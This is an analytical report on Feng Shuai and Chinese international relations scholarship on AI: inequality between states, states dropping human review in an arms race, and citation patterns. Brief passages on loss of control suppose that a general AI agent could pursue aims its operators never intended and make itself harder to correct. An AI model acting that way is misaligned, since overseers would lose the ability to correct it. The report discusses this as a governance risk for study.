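# Feng Shuai and Chinese International Relations Scholarship on AI

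## Feng Shuai and the beginnings of Chinese scholarship on AI and international relations

Feng Shuai (封帅) is a Chinese scholar of international relations at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a government-affiliated foreign-policy think tank. He has written on artificial intelligence and world politics since 2018, and his best-known argument is that AI will make states more unequal.

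International relations is the study of how states deal with one another in war, trade and diplomacy. Scholars in the field who study AI mostly ask either how it affects the distribution of power among states or how states could agree on rules for it, which they call AI governance. Feng began by studying power, but much of his recent work is on governance. He does this work at an institution that advises the Chinese government, among other things, so some background on the institution helps in understanding his arguments.

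### Feng's career and his two subjects

According to SIIS's profile *Feng Shuai*, he comes from Holingol in Inner Mongolia and holds a doctorate from East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai. He is deputy director of SIIS's Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies and secretary-general of its centre for cyberspace governance, and has published three monographs and dozens of papers. He was still the institute's assistant director when he and six others wrote the SIIS report *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian et al., 2023).

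AI is only one of his subjects. He also works on Russia and Eurasia, and on the security of China's neighbourhood. He belongs to SIIS's centre for Russian and Central Asian studies and is a part-time researcher at ECNU's Center for Russian Studies, which has the status of a Ministry of Education key research institute, as East China Normal University's page *FENG Shaolei* notes. (Feng Shaolei, the centre's director, has a different surname in Chinese.)

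Feng continued to publish on Russia after he began writing about AI. *对危机关系的多元解读* ("Multiple readings of a relationship in crisis"; Feng, Xue and Li 2024), published in ECNU's journal of Russian studies, surveys what British scholars have written about Russia since 2014. It sorts these scholars into four groups: hard-line opponents of Russia, who have become the mainstream; a growing number of moderate critics; people who work on supporting topics; and a few who still try to understand why Russia acts as it does. The survey uses the concept of an "issue network" (议题网络), roughly a map of the main questions in a field of research. Feng had used the same term in the title of a 2023 article on AI security. Xue Shikun, then a master's student at SIIS, worked with him on both the Russia survey and Feng, Xue and Ma's *Global AI Governance* (2024), which compares how the major powers govern AI.

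Feng has held two grants for AI research from the National Social Science Fund, China's main state fund for social science. The first, from 2018 (no. 18CGJ013), was for work on AI and international relations. The second, from 2024 (no. 24BGJ004), has a policy-oriented title, "Global AI Governance Process and China's Participation Pathways". Feng and his student Zhang Tianyu acknowledge the second grant in an article on international organisations in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a new Fudan University serial.

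### SIIS and what a think-tank text represents

SIIS was founded in 1960, and its first president, Jin Zhonghua, was then a vice mayor of Shanghai. Yang Jiemian, its president fifty years later, told Yan (2010), in *50 Years of a Think Tank*, that its main task in the early years was to collect information on foreign affairs and analyse it for the central and city governments. It practically ceased to exist during the Cultural Revolution. Its work partly resumed from 1970, which Yang attributed to major diplomatic events such as Richard Nixon's visit and the normalisation of relations with Japan, both in 1972. According to Yang, it had since changed from a secretive, government-controlled agency into an open academic institute.

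SIIS has stayed close to government. Its *Introduction* describes it as a policy adviser with foreign-ministry accreditation. The cyberspace centre where Feng is secretary-general is a joint venture between SIIS and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body in charge of internet policy. That commission's office published the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal to other countries. Feng, Xue and Ma cite it near the start of their article for the idea that steering AI's development is a common interest of humanity.

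SIIS also works for the city of Shanghai. Its *2014 Annual report* lists support for the Shanghai government's foreign-related activities as the first priority under service to the city. As part of that support, SIIS made policy recommendations that year for an Asian security summit that Shanghai hosted.

Yang also told Yan that institutes attached to the central government have easier access to material and can follow current events, while Shanghai should concentrate on medium-term and long-term questions. This may partly explain why rather speculative essays on AI and world order appeared at SIIS in 2018, though Yang was speaking eight years earlier and about research in general.

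Whether a Chinese author works at a university or a think tank is a fairly poor guide to how close that author is to officials, because both kinds of institution have ties to the government and to each other. Fudan University's *Full-time Faculty* page for its Institute of International Studies lists the institute as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the foreign ministry for 2025 to 2027. SIIS trains students through its own master's programmes and through doctoral programmes it runs with universities, including ECNU. Yang spoke of recruiting researchers from universities, government agencies and the military, and of sending SIIS staff to short-term posts in government.

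It is unclear how far Feng's texts reflect the government's view. The 2023 report by Lu and colleagues opens with a notice that the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect institutional positions. Chinese journals have an equivalent, and Feng, Xue and Ma include the customary statement that authors alone are responsible for what they write (文责自负).

These notices are believable up to a point. Seven people wrote the 2023 report, including a Peking University scholar and two SIIS interns, and a government would not draft a position paper that way. But SIIS published it, and the editor-in-chief was Chen Dongxiao, who was a vice president of the institute by 2010. The cover of the Chinese edition, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), also names an international communications centre (国际传播中心), and SIIS counts "advancing China's international communications" among its recent achievements. The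 report was probably intended in part to present a Chinese case to foreigners.

The content fits that reading. Lu and colleagues treat Britain's plans for an AI safety summit as a bid to control the rules, and they present China as a representative of developing countries. There is plenty of advice to Beijing, but open criticism of it would be surprising. Yang told Yan that researchers advise the government through reports, meetings with officials and conferences. The public presumably never sees much of this advice. The published articles and reports show what people consulted by officials are willing to print under their own names, so they are decent evidence of how informed Chinese scholars think but weaker evidence of what the government will do.

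### From six teams to a crowded field

In 2018 Feng and Zhou Yiqi, a colleague at SIIS, wrote that in-depth Chinese work on AI and international relations had begun only in 2017. They could name six teams: those of the scholars Pang Xun, Dong Qingling, Gao Qiqi and Chen Dingding, one at the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, and their own. The list may well leave someone out, since Feng and Zhou were insiders describing their own field. But their starting date is plausible. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who wrote the opening article of *Global AI Innovative Governance*, also treats 2017 as a turning point worldwide, because that year the United Nations took up AI governance and its telecommunication agency held the first AI for Good summit.

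Six years later, Feng, Xue and Ma complained instead that studies of AI governance had multiplied so fast, and from so many standpoints, that it had become very hard to get a clear view of the whole, and that much of the work was repetitive. Their footnote on Chinese research cites three books and five articles as examples, the oldest from 2017. It includes Gao Qiqi, who was on the 2018 list, but Feng and Zhou had not named most of the others. Four of the five articles in that issue of the journal were about AI.

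Large joint projects followed. Fifteen institutions, ranging from Wuhan University and Fudan to the People's Public Security University and a state academy for telecommunications research, jointly launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). SIIS was not among them. The fifteen sponsors are not directly comparable to the six research teams, since an institution can sponsor a report without having a team, but nobody could have assembled such a list from the field that Feng and Zhou described.

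The growth has taken institutional form in Shanghai, where Fudan University set up the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) with strong support from the municipal government. The centre organises forums, training and joint research, and its secretariat is in the Fudan Development Institute. The research areas on its *Research Team* page range from comparative regulation to brain-inspired computing and include AI security and technical risk management, so its remit is much wider than international relations.

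The centre and Shanghai People's Publishing House launched the serial in which Feng and Zhang's article appeared. It is due to come out twice a year. The first issue, published in June 2026, has eight articles by fourteen authors, on subjects as specific as the labelling of AI-generated content and the weaknesses of the European Union's AI Act. Feng is the only one of the fourteen included in the 2018 list, whether by name or as a member of the SIIS team. In his founding message, Fudan's president, Jin Li, asks for research that is both theoretical and useful to policy, and that advances "a Chinese approach to AI governance". One of the questions he sets contributors is how AI is reshaping global power structures, which is close to the question Feng started with.

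### Lu Chuanying, Fu Ying and Xue Lan

Three other people matter for placing Feng, and each came to AI by a different road.

Lu Chuanying is the closest to Feng. He works on cyberspace governance, and in 2023 and 2024 he was deputy director of SIIS's institute for public policy and innovation. He is the 2023 report's first author. At that time he was also secretary-general of the cyberspace centre, a post Feng now holds, and he helped plan the 2024 AI governance issue of the journal that published Feng, Xue and Ma.

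Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS edited a book on AI and governance in 2022, two years after Fu published an article on the key elements of an international mechanism for AI. CISS also has direct links to Shanghai. Lu was a nonresident senior fellow there in 2023, and the report he and Feng wrote that year has a page about CISS at the back.

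Xue Lan is a public-policy scholar who has long worked at Tsinghua. In 2024, he and three co-authors published a book on AI governance frameworks. Li Yan's opening article in the Fudan serial cites him in its first footnote for the point that AI differs from steam or electricity because it can decide, generate and evolve on its own.

### Narrow AI, general AI and loss of control

Narrow AI works only in particular domains, so a program that recognises faces cannot translate a treaty. General AI could solve problems across domains at about human level.

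Writing in 2018, Feng assumed that narrow AI would last for a long time. On that assumption, AI is a set of specialised tools, and the pressing questions are which states own them and how far leaders come to depend on them. The possibility of a machine with its own plans hardly matters. By 2023, however, Lu and colleagues, including Feng, were writing that humanity seemed to have reached the threshold of general AI. At the Shanghai Forum three years later, Feng (2026) described an "era of AI agents" in *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*. Feng said that these agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had begun to move from the digital world into robots, cars and healthcare.

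Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Chinese authors use the phrase in two settings that are easily confused. The first is military. Officers might approve targets that a system proposes because they have no time to check them, or the automated forces of two countries might respond to each other faster than anyone can stop them. Feng addressed this setting at the Shanghai Forum, where he said that armed forces had built large language models into their command systems and greatly shortened the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The second setting is AI in general, where the fear is that a capable system, civilian or military, could evade human correction.

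Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Such harm could result from loss of control or from a person deliberately using AI to build a weapon. The AI divide is the unequal distribution among countries of computing power, data, skills, models and influence over rules. It is not a catastrophic risk in this sense, even if it does great damage to poorer states.

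The texts do not always keep these things apart. In the Fudan serial, Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi end a survey of Western think tanks with the prospect of limited safety talks between China and the West to prevent loss of control and reduce miscalculation. They list model verification, catastrophic risks and nuclear stability as topics for the talks, so "loss of control" could refer to a missile crisis, a runaway AI system, or both.

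## The theoretical essays: how AI widens gaps between states and weakens human control

In 2018, Feng argued that AI will widen the gaps between states, with a few states gaining. That same year, he and Zhou Yiqi argued that competition will push states to take people out of their strategic decisions, which would endanger all states.

*International Relations in the Age of AI: Towards a Changing and Unequal World* is the main statement of the first argument. This long article appeared in the first 2018 issue of the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. Feng discussed similar topics in *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, an English essay for the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which conducts unofficial diplomacy. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it around July 2018, because it mentions the Communist Party congress of October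 2017 and some of its sentences match remarks he made to a newspaper in July 2018. He also wrote an article on AI and national security with Lu Chuanying in 2018.

### From capital and data to an unequal world

Feng starts from the point that developing AI takes large investments over many years, huge amounts of data and people with rare skills. Few countries or companies have all three. Deep learning, the method behind the boom, trains many-layered networks to find patterns in examples, and works best when the goal is clear and the data are plentiful. When Feng wrote, large multinationals already held most of the important data and the advanced technology, and he expected some countries to have a monopoly in the early years of narrow AI.

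Feng also expected lasting unemployment, because the AI industry makes money by replacing human labour with machines. Unlike people laid off in a recession, workers replaced by machines cannot hope to get their jobs back when the economy recovers, and their number grows with each new field that AI enters. The gains go mostly to the owners of capital. Feng expected wealth gaps to grow between individuals, between industries (within five to ten years) and between countries.

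Poorer countries often rely on cheap labour to attract factories and pay for their development. They can no longer count on this if machines make labour less valuable. Feng thought that capital and talent would flow to the countries already ahead, and that developing countries had only a limited time left to modernise.

Feng adds a strategic argument to this fairly familiar economic one. He treats dealings between states as a game of incomplete information, in which no player knows everything about the others' strength, interests or resolve. Leaders have traditionally relied on their own judgement to estimate what they don't know. Feng thought that AI could put probabilities on the risks, propose moves that people would not think of and learn an opponent's habits from repeated encounters. In the South China Morning Post's July 2018 article *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour*,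 he described a contest between a state with such a system and a state without one as "almost a one-way, transparent confrontation".

AI weapons widen the gap further. Once an unmanned weapon has learned to fight, its owner can copy the training to every weapon of the same type, so losing some of them matters less. Few or no soldiers die on the side that uses them. Feng concluded that war would become cheaper and politically easier for big countries, which would make them less restrained and drive an arms race between them.

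Weak states have sometimes made up for their weakness with better tactics or shrewder diplomacy. Feng thought AI would take this option away. A traditional army would find it harder and harder to compensate through tactics, and a foreign ministry without AI would be worse at every part of its job, from judging risks to carrying out decisions. In the Chinese essays he added that weak states might therefore turn to extreme means. If ordinary resistance is hopeless, methods a government would otherwise avoid become more attractive, and strong states may end up less safe too.

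This last step seems the most original part of the argument. Rich states have always been able to buy more weapons, but a poor state could have a brilliant general or negotiator. If Feng is right, rich states will be able to buy good judgement too. He and Zhou used the term "divide risk" (鸿沟风险) for the resulting danger that the power gap between a few large states and the rest will grow until nobody can close it.

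Not every step in Feng's argument supports a permanent gap. In the English essay, he limits the monopoly to "some time" in the early period, which leaves room for others to catch up. And if an owner can copy a trained system to a thousand drones at little cost, another state might also be able to buy, steal or download it. A permanent gap requires something hard to copy, such as the computing power to run the system or the data to keep it up to date. The leaders' profits could help sustain the gap, since in Feng's account they pay for more research and attract more talent. But a self-reinforcing lead can still end, and he doesn't show why this one wouldn't.

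### Companies, scientists and China

Feng expected companies as well as states to gain from AI. Since large companies control data and algorithms, he thought they would come to share powers over finance and information that used to belong to governments. They would provide smaller countries with services that those countries' governments could not supply, and bargain with states over other matters in return. They would have no legal right to use force, so they would compete peacefully.

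He also predicted that the small group of leading AI scientists would become an international force. Very few people could do the core work and nobody could easily replace them, so they would have a say in technical standards and in the moral rules of the new society. Feng thought they could help build agreement across borders. But he expected governments and companies, despite their own disputes, to work together to end the scientists' control over the technology.

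States would remain the most important actors in this scheme because they keep control of security, taxation and the lawful use of force. The least convincing part of the scheme is the scientists' independence. Feng himself saw the ability to hire AI talent from all over the world as a strength of Chinese internet companies, and a scientist who depends on a company for a salary and computers isn't obviously a separate power.

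In the essay, Feng presented China as a likely winner. The AI revolution would be the first industrial revolution that China entered at the technological frontier. Feng pointed to heavy domestic investment, to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and to an internet population of more than 750 million in 2017, which supplied both data and a market for new products. He gave even more weight to the state's industrial planning. He wrote that these advantages could give China an important place in the new international system.

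These same things cause inequality elsewhere in his argument: giant companies, masses of data and a state able to direct resources. Feng warned of an era of growing inequality and, a few paragraphs later, advised China on how to do well in it. The English essay has no plan for the countries left behind. The later SIIS writing that presents China as a representative of developing countries therefore adds a concern Feng had not developed in 2018.

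### How competition removes human review

Feng's article with Zhou divides a state's strategic action into four stages. If a neighbour moves troops towards the border, for example, the government has to work out what the neighbour intends (assessment) and choose a response (decision). It then has to get forces, money and allies ready (mobilisation) and carry out the response (execution). AI can help at every stage, but human control depends most on whether a person still makes the decision.

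In what Feng and Zhou called the "first-mover" mode, a person makes the decisions. The state that adopts AI early gets better assessments and faster execution, and its leaders use the AI's output as advice. The Chinese foreign ministry seems to have worked in roughly this way in 2018. The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry was already using an early system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and that the system had vetted nearly all foreign investment projects in recent years. A researcher at the academy told the newspaper that the system could not make strategic decisions and would never replace diplomats. Zhang Lili, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, called it a "fundamental principle" that a human must make the ultimate decision.

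Feng and Zhou doubted that such a principle would survive once several states had the technology. They called the next mode "data-algorithm competition", in which rivals all have AI and the outcome depends on whose data and algorithms are better. Human review takes time. A state that is behind can't quickly get better data, but it can act faster by accepting the system's recommendations without review. Its rivals then drop review as well to keep up. This can happen even if no government wants machines in charge, because each is trying not to lose.

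This is dangerous because of what Feng and Zhou called the black-box risk (黑箱风险). The people who build a deep-learning system can't say exactly which patterns it has found, so a leader who receives its advice can't follow the reasoning behind it. Review at least lets a leader reject advice that looks absurd, but without it a mistake goes straight into mobilisation and execution, and perhaps into the rival's system, which has to respond to it. Feng and Zhou remarked that all states share the risk of technology getting out of control, by which they meant loss of control in the military sense.

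A small example with invented numbers shows why states might accept such a risk. The example is this report's own, not Feng and Zhou's. States A and B each choose whether to keep or drop human review, and a higher number means a better result for that state.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A drops review** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

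If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. So A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the table, Feng and Zhou describe both states starting at 3. The one that is behind drops review to get 4, and the other follows because 2 is better than 1.

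A promise to keep review doesn't change these payoffs, but a verifiable agreement can. Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability *q*, and a state loses *p* when they catch it. Dropping review is then worth 4 − *qp* if the other state complies and 2 − *qp* if it doesn't, while keeping review is still worth 3 or 1. Keeping review is therefore better in both cases when *qp* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be greater than 10.

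The penalty could simply be the other state's reaction. If the game repeats, a state that secretly drops review gains 1 in each round until the other finds out. After that, both go without review, and it loses 1 in every round compared with both keeping it. Cheating benefits the state overall if discovery is slow, but not if discovery is quick and the two states expect to deal with each other for a long time.

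Quick discovery would be difficult here because human review happens inside a command system, where an inspector can't count it the way they count missiles. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still formally reviewing them. An agreement would probably have to cover things that leave a trace, such as minimum delays or records of who approved what and when.

The table also gives both states the same numbers, which is unrealistic. Qi Haotian (2025), a scholar at Peking University, argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") that states and other actors judge the level of AI risk differently, which makes their safety measures and willingness to cooperate unequal too. Qi sorts AI relations between countries by how high the risk is and how easily people can recognise it. Military uses are typically high-risk, while the risks that are hard to recognise come from complex interactions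 and slow, indirect effects. Dropping review could well be both high-risk and hard to recognise. A government that doesn't see the danger would rate the outcome in which both states drop review close to 3 and would have little reason to accept inspectors.

### The premise of narrow AI

Both arguments rest on Feng's assumption that AI would stay narrow for a long time. His English essay describes two later stages, general AI and superintelligence. General AI would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation without the other person noticing that it is a machine) and take over most routine jobs. Feng thought general AI "almost unlikely" under existing methods and cited the US National Science and Technology Council, which expected it to take decades. He considered superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human minds, mostly imaginary and a matter for philosophers. He regarded work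 that went beyond narrow AI as science fiction rather than research.

This was a normal view in 2018. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) also treats human-level AI as unlikely. Michael Horowitz's 2018 article on AI and the balance of power is mainly about narrow applications, according to a University of Pennsylvania page. An international relations scholar building a theory on general AI at the time would have had little evidence to work with.

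The premise has nevertheless failed much sooner than Feng expected. In late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove new mathematical theorems, discuss foreign policy and carry out computer tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Such a model may not fully meet Feng's definition, which requires human-level ability in every dimension, but it is clearly not narrow. By 2026 Feng himself was talking about an era of AI agents.

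His reason for the premise was weak even at the time. He observed that designers don't know what patterns a deep-learning system has found, and inferred that such methods would hardly produce general AI. But how well people understand a system doesn't determine how many things it can do. Today's general models came out of deep learning and are still largely black boxes.

Other Chinese scholars now treat as research much that was once considered science fiction. For a governance forum at the World AI Conference, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a Fudan University report on changing risks and ethical responses in "the age of superintelligence" (*超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*). In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, Li and Wu call AI a "new species". David Daokui Li is a Tsinghua economist who once served on China's Monetary Policy Committee, so philosophers are no longer the only ones using such language.

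Without the premise, Feng's argument about jobs gets stronger. He imagined AI spreading from field to field as companies developed a product for each, whereas a general model can be used in many fields at once. The effect on inequality between states is harder to predict. The best general models cost far more to build than a specialised tool, which favours the richest states. But a small state with access to one good model can get help with diplomacy, medicine and tax collection without collecting its own data for each.

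The argument about control changes more. Feng and Zhou feared that people would stop checking a tool they didn't understand, but that tool had no aims beyond the task its owner gave it. A general agent that works for hours, uses other software and makes plans could pursue something its operators never intended and make itself harder to correct. The 2018 framework has a place for this broader loss of control only in the stage that Feng left to philosophy. The race would still work as he and Zhou described, but each government would give up more when it dropped review.

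### AI as a rational decision-maker

Feng's other doubtful assumption is that AI gives impartial advice. He called it "an objective and neutral decision-making system" with a purely rational attitude that only its parameters could affect. He told the South China Morning Post that humans can never escape the influence of hormones or glucose, and that an AI system "would not even consider the moral factors that conflict with strategic goals".

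Feng was right that programs don't get tired, which is a real advantage in a crisis. But his own essay gives reasons to doubt that they are neutral. If designers can't see what a system has learned, they can't know that it has learned something objective. Feng also warned that companies could use the black box of their algorithms to show the public what they wanted it to see, and an algorithm run by a foreign ministry seems just as open to manipulation.

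Ignoring morality isn't neutral either. Somebody has to choose the strategic goals and decide that a civilian's death, for example, counts for nothing against them. A system that pursues those goals without hesitation is efficiently carrying out that person's values.

Tan Wei-en (2019), writing in Taiwan, reports the view of the Oxford researcher Akın Ünver that any technology built on massive data carries biases of measurement and coding, so AI is never objective or neutral. Researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post said that data are missing for some countries, that Chinese agencies did not always share what they had, and that an operator can change the results by altering some parameters. They added that AI needs clear goals, which diplomats sometimes lack at the start. Feng, by contrast, had assumed that strategy offers both clear goals and rich data. Chatham House is closer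 to the researchers' view and describes politics, especially between states, as perhaps one of the hardest human activities to automate.

In *人工智能与国际关系学* ("AI and the study of international relations"), Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025) argue that scholars of international relations have long simplified their subject by assuming rational actors, and so have lost sight of human complexity and free will. Pang led one of the six teams that Feng and Zhou listed in 2018. Tang and Pang also hold that AI can imitate intelligence and kindness but has no inner experience of either. Feng praised AI for coming closest to rational choice, but if Tang and Pang are right, rational choice is a theorist's simplification, and an AI that fits it well may still misread a frightened or proud opponent.

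This matters for the race between states, which depends on the AI system working well. In the table above, a state that drops review while its rival keeps it gets 4, which assumes that the time saved outweighs the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. If the system makes enough bad mistakes to lower that payoff to 2.5, a state whose rival keeps review does better to keep it too, since 3 is more than 2.5. It would still drop review if it expected its rival to do so, because 2 is more than 1. The two states would then need confidence in each other more than penalties, and they might gain some of it by sharing evidence of how such systems fail. But leaders who believe that AI is objective and purely rational will assume the payoff is 4 even if it is lower.

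## The citation record: who has taken up, cited or disputed the inequality argument

Since Feng made the inequality argument, many authors have written that AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, but the ones discussed here credit the idea to other people or to nobody. A Russian scholar has criticised Feng by name, but for his trust in AI as an objective adviser.

An author who cites Feng has at least come across his work, and one who argues with him has thought it worth answering. An author who makes a similar claim without naming him may have read him, but may just as well have read the same foreign reports he did, so agreement alone doesn't show influence. The handful of texts considered here are too few to show how widely Chinese scholars cite Feng, but they give some idea of who gets credit for the inequality argument.

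### A critic in Moscow

Igor Denisov works at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. In *Artificial Intelligence and China's Diplomatic Strategy*, Denisov (2025) places the early Feng among Chinese experts who believed that AI was universal, objective and neutral. He argues that Feng ignored the legal, political and cultural obstacles to handing strategy over to algorithms.

Denisov gives the example of a territorial dispute, arguing that no algorithm can resolve it objectively if the two governments don't agree on what counts as a source of truth. This is a good objection to AI as a neutral judge but a weaker one to the inequality argument, which depends only on one side getting more out of AI than the other. A government can use AI to predict a rival's next move in a dispute over an island without settling who owns it.

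Denisov lists two of Feng's works: the essay on AI and the international system, in a Chinese version he dates to 2019, and a 2025 article on digital diplomacy by Feng, Ye Kaina and Xue Shikun. He doesn't list the 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs Review*, where Feng made the inequality argument most fully.

Denisov comes closest to the inequality argument when he repeats Feng's remark to the South China Morning Post that players without AI would be at an absolute disadvantage. He uses it to explain why going without AI looks like a losing choice despite the technology's technical problems, and he isn't discussing poor countries there.

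When he does discuss them, he credits CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. His summary of its experts' views includes the claims that small and weak countries will depend more on great powers, that manufacturing will return to rich economies, and that many developing countries may permanently lose their chance to industrialise. Feng had published a similar argument in early 2018, before CISS existed (Denisov dates its founding to November 2018), though the CISS experts may not have got it from him.

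The example also shows the limits of citation counts. A database would record Denisov's article as one citation for each of two works by Feng, and the record would be the same if he had agreed with everything in them. It would miss the newspaper quotation. A high count suggests that people in the field know a work, or at least think they should mention it, but finding out what they took from it requires reading the sentence around each citation. A low count is weak evidence of low influence on policy, because SIIS researchers also advise officials through reports and meetings that are not cited.

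### What Feng took back

Denisov adds that Feng later revised his views considerably. In the 2025 article, Feng and his co-authors propose "hybrid diplomacy" (*hunhe waijiao*), which divides a diplomat's work into two kinds of competence. AI can help with the cognitive kind, such as collecting data, assessing risks and estimating probabilities. People keep doing the empathic kind, such as building trust and negotiating informally. They expect diplomacy to change fundamentally only if the rules of world politics do, which will take a long time.

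Denisov suspects that events changed Feng's mind, and mentions the Covid-19 pandemic and Donald Trump's return to the White House as cases that algorithms interpreted poorly. The pandemic is a plausible reason, but Trump's return is less so. The article appeared in the first 2025 issue of its journal, so Feng and his co-authors had probably written most of it before the November 2024 election.

This revision also matters for inequality, though Denisov doesn't make the connection. In 2018, Feng thought that AI would stop weak states from making up for their weakness with shrewd diplomacy. If trust and informal bargaining remain human work, a poor country with gifted negotiators keeps some of that advantage. Its opponents would still have better information, so the two sides wouldn't be equal. The revision weakens the most original step in the argument, but the economic and military steps don't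 depend on that one.

### Similar arguments, other footnotes

Huang Zhong of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies makes an argument very close to Feng's without citing him. His *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("AI and international relations in the next ten years", 2019) calls the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟) a new source of inequality in international politics. Like Feng, he considers only narrow AI. He thinks the winner may well take all, because chips, algorithms and data need heavy investment and the technology improves quickly, and that countries that depend on cheap labour could face ruin.

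Huang supports this with a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add about $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. China would gain $7 trillion and North America $3.7 trillion, together more than two-thirds of the total. Latin America would gain $0.5 trillion.

A year later, Huang (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), argued that AI weapons would widen the power gap between North and South. When he discusses the risk that developing countries end up permanently on the margins, he cites a 2018 article by Gao Qiqi, who led another of the six teams on Feng and Zhou's list. Huang's article doesn't mention Feng either.

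Huang also differs in his explanation, blaming an unjust capitalist system that he thinks AI makes worse. In 2019 he saw nuclear weapons as a limit on the military gap, a point Feng's argument leaves out. He expected them to keep AI from changing the basic balance of military power, since a warhead does its damage whether it lands a millimetre or a kilometre from the target. By 2020 he was less confident, because AI could help an attacker find hidden missiles and destroy them first. He concluded that small states under pressure would want nuclear weapons even more. Acquiring them would be a very dangerous form of the extreme means that Feng had warned weak states might turn to.

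Huang also changed his mind about strategy. In 2019 he argued that AI was better than people only in games like Go, where both players see the whole board, and that war is different because neither side knows everything about the other. In 2020 he cited AlphaStar, a program that had beaten professional players at *StarCraft II*, a war game with incomplete information. This brought him closer to Feng's view of AI as a strategist, though he still did not mention Feng.

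In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("AI's challenges to international security and their governance", 2023), Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues at CISS cite Fu Ying, its founding chair, for the claim that AI will change the balance of power between states. (Feng Ziwen's surname is 冯, while Feng Shuai's is 封.) They also describe how states under pressure from an arms race may keep relaxing the safety limits on AI weapons. This is close to Feng Shuai and Zhou's argument about dropping human review, but the paper cites the American analyst Paul Scharre for it.

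In Taiwan, Yang Weiren's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Relations* (2025) describes a world with two centres, the United States and China, and other countries that depend on them. Yang writes that AI widens the gap between centre and periphery, and cites two English-language articles. He does not cite Feng, but his footnotes contain hardly any mainland scholarship on international relations, so little can be inferred about Feng in particular.

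Who gets cited seems to depend partly on where an author works and what language the sources are in. It probably also matters that the basic idea is fairly obvious, since someone who knows what it takes to develop AI could conclude without Feng that most countries will fall behind. Repeating a less obvious step, such as the claim that weak countries will no longer be able to make up for their weakness with clever diplomacy, would be better evidence of borrowing, but none of these authors repeats that claim.

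### From inequality to the AI divide

More recent Chinese work tends to treat the AI divide as a governance problem. *大国博弈下的人工智能不平等* (2025) ("Inequality in AI amid great-power rivalry"), from a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, covers the concentration of data, unequal chances to develop and the contest over who gets a say. Its remedies include fairness reviews of algorithms and computing power, shared infrastructure, technical assistance and multilateral rule-making. Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing (2024) apply similar concerns to trade in *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理* ("AI's effects on the security of global industrial chains amid great-power rivalry, and their governance"). They argue that great-power rivalry has led to monopolies of computing power and control over data, which make countries technologically dependent and distribute the gains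 from industrial chains unequally.

Both parallel Feng's work and are evidence that his theme has become common. Unlike his 2018 essays, they rest on the assumption that policy can do something about the problem. In those essays, Feng wrote as if the gap would follow from the technology itself, and his advice was for China.

His own work has since moved in the same direction. The main actors in the 2018 essays were states, companies and scientists, while his 2026 article with Zhang Tianyu in *Global AI Innovative Governance* is about international organisations and their strategies. It follows AI governance from consensus to rules to implementation, and also discusses the digital divide.

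That sequence helps show where inequality would enter. A poor country can take part in building consensus relatively easily, because its vote in the UN General Assembly counts the same as any other. Writing technical rules takes specialists, whom Feng had expected to gather in the countries already ahead. Implementation can be the hardest part, since a government that can't examine a foreign company's model will struggle to enforce a rule about it. A country with an equal vote at the start could therefore have very little influence by the end.

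The same issue has an article by Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan, and Guan Hang on the Global South's strategies in AI governance. Their title credits latecomers with "normative agency", meaning that countries behind in the technology can still help shape the rules. This is more hopeful than Feng's 2018 account. One other article among the issue's eight has the Global South in its title.

Li Yan's opening article in *Global AI Innovative Governance* describes a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution that created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. If Feng was right about what makes states unequal, better representation in these bodies helps a country only as far as it leads to computing power, data or skills.

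### Accounts that conflict with Feng's

Cai Cuihong argues in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), written in 2025 or later, that AI both sharpens and restrains great-power rivalry. The Thucydides trap is the hypothesis that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. Cai agrees that AI strengthens military and economic power and intensifies competition over technology and standards. But she thinks China and the United States also hold back because their industries depend on each other, they face common risks, and their technical communities work together. She calls the result "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争).

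Cai disputes the Thucydides trap rather than replying to Feng, but her argument conflicts with his on whether AI makes great powers less restrained. Feng thought it would, while Cai describes factors that would still give them reasons to avoid war. One of those factors has weakened because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nothing Cai says contradicts Feng's argument about inequality, since two great powers could live in peace, trade with each other and still leave everyone else behind. Her account even slightly supports his argument, because two cooperating powers could set the standards for the rest.

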